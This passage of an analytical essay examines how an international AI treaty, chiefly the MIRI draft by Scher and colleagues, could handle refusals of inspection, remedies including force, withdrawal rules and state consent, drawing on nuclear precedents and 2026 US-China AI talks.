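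On this point, the nuclear record is less encouraging than he implies. Iran applied the Additional Protocol for five years, half his shortest estimate. Gaps would also do more harm in AI. The quickest IAEA finding, against North Korea, took 51 days. In that time, the hypothetical warehouse of 10,000 H100s, running at full speed, could finish 43 training runs at the MIRI ceiling.

Nuclear inspectors who got in late could still find evidence. They found uranium particles at Varamin 16 years after the site was demolished and at Turquzabad several months after the ground was scraped, and from these the agency learned what Iran had left out of its declarations. AI inspectors may find no comparable traces of deleted logs.

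## Who judges a refusal, and what can follow

The United States and China would be the most important countries to inspect under an AI treaty, because most frontier development takes place there. Each also has a veto in the UN Security Council. If an inspection body reported the United States to the Council for keeping inspectors out of a data centre, the United States could block any penalty.

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a Security Council member involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends ways to settle it peacefully, but may vote on binding measures such as sanctions. A permanent member can thus veto sanctions against itself. It can also protect its allies, as Russia protected Syria. An AI treaty would therefore need its own judge, and penalties that the parties could apply without the Security Council.

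### Four possible judges

The IAEA's Board of Governors takes most decisions by majority, and it found Iran in non-compliance although China and Russia voted against the finding. An accused state can't block a majority alone, but it can look for allies, and its accusers may wait years until they are sure of winning. China would probably expect to lose such votes on an AI council, because Scher and colleagues anticipate adding states with particular leverage over AI development, and several of the most likely candidates, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, are American allies.

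The consensus rule in Article III of their agreement removes that worry, but it lets either power block a finding against itself. The rule covers all "proactive" council decisions, but the agreement does not define "proactive". An accuser might argue that ruling on a complaint is reactive, so the rule does not cover it, but Article III has no other voting rule for such a decision.

The two powers would also have influence over the officials who investigate them. The council appoints the technical body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and its members pay the regular budget. Neither power could dismiss a Director-General alone, but either could deny a second term to one who had criticised it. Even so, both powers would probably accept consensus more readily than any other rule, and it could work against a third country if both wanted to act.

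A court would be more independent and can move quickly in an emergency. In March 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, 18 days after Ukraine applied, but Russia ignored the order. Final judgments usually take years, and powerful states have defied them too. China took no part in the Philippines' case over the South China Sea and rejected the tribunal's award in 2016. In 1986 the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with a judgment in Nicaragua's favour. An accused state may also be able to keep a case out of court if the AI treaty follows the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sends disputes to the International Court of Justice only by mutual consent.

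If each party judges for itself whether a refusal is a breach, it can decide within hours and the accused cannot block the decision, but nobody else has to believe the finding. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations that Russia denied. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, and no neutral body had ruled on the accusation. Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty either.

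| Judge | Speed | Independence | Can the accused block the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council by majority | Days if the treaty sets a deadline; the IAEA Board has taken from 51 days to 6 years | Limited, because governments vote with their allies | Only with enough allies |
| Council by consensus | As fast as its most reluctant member | None from its own members | Yes, if it or a close ally is a member |
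| Court or arbitral panel | Weeks for an emergency order, usually years for a judgment | High | Often, by refusing jurisdiction; it can also ignore the ruling |
| Each party for itself | Hours | None | No |

Drafters could combine these judges. The inspection body would record a missed deadline without a vote. A standing panel, appointed when the treaty began so that nobody had to assemble it in a crisis, would then have a few days to rule on the state's excuse. The council would decide only the penalty. The United States or China could still reject the ruling and block the penalty, but neither could stop the panel from publishing its reasons, so other governments would not have to rely on the accuser's word when deciding how to act.

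### The remedies in MIRI's draft

Article XI of the agreement by Scher and colleagues sets out steps that start with consultation and end with a recommendation to use force, which Article XII governs. The table lists them roughly in order of severity.

| Step | Who decides | Could the United States or China block it when accused? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a concern, with a reply due in 5 days | Any party | No |
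| Further documents, closed technical sessions or a challenge inspection | The council | Yes |
| Finding of a violation, with extra monitoring or limits on AI work | The council | Yes |
| Surrender of AI hardware | The council | Yes |
| Call for sanctions | The council | Yes |
| Trade, asset and visa restrictions | Each party | No |
| Appeal to the UN Security Council | Each party | It could veto any binding response |
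| Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes | Each party | No |

Under the consensus rule, if one of the two powers is accused, it can block mild remedies such as extra monitoring, but not the harshest ones, which another party may use without the council's approval. The rule could therefore push the two powers towards sanctions or sabotage instead of an agreed inspection. If the council could order extra monitoring without the accused's vote, the powers would have a moderate step to take first.

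The agreement calls the forceful measures Protective Actions. To take them, a party needs "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is carrying out, or is about to carry out, activities aimed at superintelligence that violate the listed articles. The measures must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the party should first try sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.

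The party must also publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. It may not annex territory or try to change the government. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended, once the other side has verifiably given up or destroyed the chips, or once the party itself decides that the threat is over. The remaining parties promise not to retaliate. The council reviews each action afterwards, but the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

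### Reciprocal suspension and the loss of chips

A government can also respond to a refusal by suspending some of its own duties. If China closed a data centre to American inspectors, the United States could close one of similar size to Chinese inspectors. That response would be proportionate and easy to reverse, but each government would know less about the other. The United States responded to Russia in much the same way under New START in 2023.

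Suspending the training limit would be much more dangerous, since it could restart the race. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Neither government could therefore wait long for inspectors to find out what had happened. It would be safer to suspend the benefits of membership, such as shared computing, while keeping the limit and the remaining inspections in force.

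Losing access to chips could hurt a state more than losing voting rights hurt Syria. A country that imports all its chips could not easily expand or replace its data centres. The sanction would work slowly, though, because chips already installed would keep running unless the council also ordered the state to surrender them.

The United States already restricts China's access to AI chips for other purposes. On 16 November 2026, three days before a summit between the two presidents, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count the new restrictions among the tests of the countries' improved relationship.

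A threat to cut off chips can encourage China to comply only if complying would let it keep buying them. The United States would have to offer a compliant China more than it sells now, which would mean giving up part of its present policy. China may also need American chips less over time. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy under licence, as China tries to develop its own, though he thinks it is probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

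### How a mistaken finding could lead to force

Under Article II of the agreement by Scher and colleagues, unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence, so the accuser does not have to prove what the developer intended. But this assumption makes an error in counting training compute more dangerous, because Article XII permits force against activities aimed at superintelligence. An unauthorised training run slightly above 10^24 FLOP, smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek-R1, would be treated as such an activity. The attacker would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate.

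Accusations could often be wrong. Suppose analysts examine satellite and electricity data for 1,000 large buildings, 10 of which hide a banned training run. If they identify nine of the 10 and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the other 990, they would accuse about 19 sites, about 10 of them wrongly.

Inspectors could clear most of the innocent sites by visiting them. If an honest state refused a visit to protect military secrets, its accuser would have only the original evidence, which in this example is wrong slightly more often than right. The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how much harm such an error can do.

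The legal basis for an attack would also be weak. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues argue that threats from superintelligence may develop so quickly that self-defence requires acting earlier. Many international lawyers would accept force against an attack that was about to happen, but a training run is not an armed attack. The parties' promise not to retaliate would not bind a state outside the agreement, and a nuclear-armed party might break it. The Charter also prevails over other treaties where they conflict.

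Scher and colleagues reply that governments will use force against a sufficiently serious threat whatever a treaty permits. They think that saying so openly strengthens deterrence and lets the treaty limit how governments act. The American and Israeli attacks on Iran support the first claim, because no clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty authorised them. But Article XII sets few limits that apply before an attack begins. It could at least require a party to request an inspection first and show its evidence to an independent panel, with a very short deadline in an emergency.

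### Goldschmidt's temporary powers

A finding of non-compliance could lead to more inspection before sanctions or force. In 2008, Goldschmidt proposed that the Security Council pass a general resolution before any case arose. Under it, whenever the IAEA reported a state for non-compliance, the Council would adopt a binding resolution that temporarily gave inspectors wider powers at the agency's request.

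Inspectors would get immediate access to places, people, documents and equipment. They could choose where to hold interviews, record them, examine original documents, take photographs, use their own transport and open a regional office. The state could object to an inspector, but it would have to give reasons, which the agency's Director General could reject. The powers would end once the Board confirmed that all open questions were resolved.

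The Director General would report within 60 days on whether the state was cooperating fully. If it was not, the Council would order it to suspend uranium enrichment and other sensitive work. If the state still defied the Council after another 60 days, all countries would have to stop military cooperation with it. Goldschmidt chose that penalty because it would pressure the government without harming the population.

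Goldschmidt argues that, with such a resolution in place, the Board would most likely have reported Iran in November 2003, more than two years earlier than it did. Governments might equally have delayed longer, knowing that a finding would set off a series of binding demands. His proposal also depends on several later votes. The general resolution would state that the Council "shall forthwith adopt" each further resolution, but it could not prevent a permanent member from vetoing one and stopping the process. Goldschmidt identifies the hope of a veto as one of the greatest obstacles to deterring violations.

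An AI treaty could avoid those votes by including the temporary powers in its text. The parties would accept them on joining, and the powers would begin after a finding unless the council voted to stop them, much as UN sanctions returned to Iran in 2025. Inspectors might have 60 days to question staff, copy original logs and visit related sites without separate approval. But a council that worked by consensus might never make a finding against its own members. The treaty could instead start the 60 days when a state missed the deadline for admitting inspectors, which would not require a vote.

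Wider powers would help when a government admitted inspectors but answered slowly or incompletely, because each new right would remove a way of delaying them. They would not help if the state refused to let inspectors in. The United States and China might also accept temporary powers more readily than permanent ones, since the extra access would end once the inspectors' questions were resolved.

### Leaving the treaty

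Arms-control treaties usually let a state leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice. Article XV of the agreement by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice. It also requires the state to hand over or permanently disable every cluster larger than 16 H100s, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment, before it leaves. Scher and colleagues found no ready precedent for this condition. A state that has left is still subject to Protective Actions.

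Notice alone would give the other parties little protection. At 40 per cent utilisation, a state that left with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling, in its first month outside the treaty. Removing the chips would force the state to rebuild, which would give other governments time to respond.

But a government that believes its survival is at stake is unlikely to scrap its chips first, and nobody could safely force the United States or China to do so. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make work, and suggest some that governments could install in advance. The two powers could fit kill switches in each other's clusters. Chips could be designed to stop working without regular approval from several parties, or countries could place important AI infrastructure in a third country, which could confiscate it.

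Each of these devices would create a new danger. A rival or a hacker could use a kill switch to shut down the computers that hospitals and banks rely on. Under a licensing system, one power could threaten to withhold approval during an unrelated dispute. A third country holding the infrastructure would face pressure from both sides. The devices would make withdrawal harder, but governments might refuse to join a treaty that required them.

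A narrower rule could stop a state from leaving to escape an investigation, as North Korea tried to do in 1993. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawal does not cancel obligations already created by carrying out a treaty. The Security Council affirmed in Resolution 1887 (2009) that a state remains responsible for violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty it committed before withdrawing. An AI treaty could add that no withdrawal takes effect while an inspection request is outstanding, and that inspectors keep their full powers throughout the notice period. This rule would be easier to accept than a duty to destroy chips, but it would not prevent a compliant state from leaving and then training a larger model.

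### Consent and the right to leave

Critics of strict exit rules argue that inspections are legitimate only if the inspected states consented to them and can refuse or leave without losing everything. Past treaties give them some reason to worry. Participants in a research hackathon coded 128 arms-control agreements for inspectors' access, the burden of compliance and the right to challenge a finding. Agreements that gave inspectors more access also tended to impose a heavier burden, but without a matching increase in the right to challenge findings. Treaties between two states had stronger inspection powers and heavy duties, while those with many members had weaker inspection powers and more consultation.

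The coding records what treaties contain but doesn't measure which countries they burden in practice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons but not of the five recognised nuclear powers' arsenals. An AI body open to every country might similarly give most governments a seat and a complaints procedure while leaving control of inspections with the countries that have the most computing power.

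The agreement by Scher and colleagues is open to this objection. Ordinary parties may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. But an amendment takes effect as soon as the council's members agree, so a country could join on one set of terms and later be bound by others it had opposed. It could leave only by giving up all its large clusters. Countries that never joined would still be subject to Protective Actions, so even the decision to join would not be entirely free.

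An unfair treaty may also be unstable. India rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, built nuclear weapons and gained international standing. Other governments could conclude that they would do better by acquiring AI than by accepting limits on it.

Scher and colleagues take the opposite view because they think a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. On that assumption, a state that withdrew to build one would impose the risk on billions of people who had not consented to it. Letting states leave freely would also weaken the agreement for those that stayed, because each would have to prepare for the others to leave. The comparison with India is also limited, because a government may be safer with a nuclear weapon but would gain no safety from an AI that nobody could control.

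The disagreement depends largely on how likely that danger is. People who put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent, a figure that Scher and colleagues use, may accept rules that make leaving very hard. Those who think the danger remote may see the same rules as a way for two powers to control everyone else's computing. Some changes would make the treaty fairer without making it easier to leave and build larger models. Amendments could require the support of most parties as well as the council, and any accused state could have the right to answer before an independent panel. A state that left could be allowed to keep using existing AI services in monitored data centres abroad.

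### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun formal talks on AI, but the published agenda does not include inspections. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on 20 September 2026 to discuss trade and AI (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

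*玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists three possible subjects for the China-US AI dialogue in November. The article is by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, and was republished by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. First, the governments would try to agree on what counts as a major AI risk. Second, they would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a government failed to report. Third, they would discuss AI governance more broadly and give other countries more of a voice.

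Bessent described a similar agenda on 10 November, saying the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that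 neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網). That article counts the September talks as the first round, but the American announcement described the November talks as inaugural.

The proposed response to a failure to report an incident is the item closest to verification. Without access to companies' records, one government could rarely prove that the other had known about an incident and concealed it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

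Scher and colleagues outline a possible path to their agreement, with joint declarations and secure communication channels in the first two stages. The two powers would not begin testing ways to verify how chips are used until the third stage, and even that looks distant. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".
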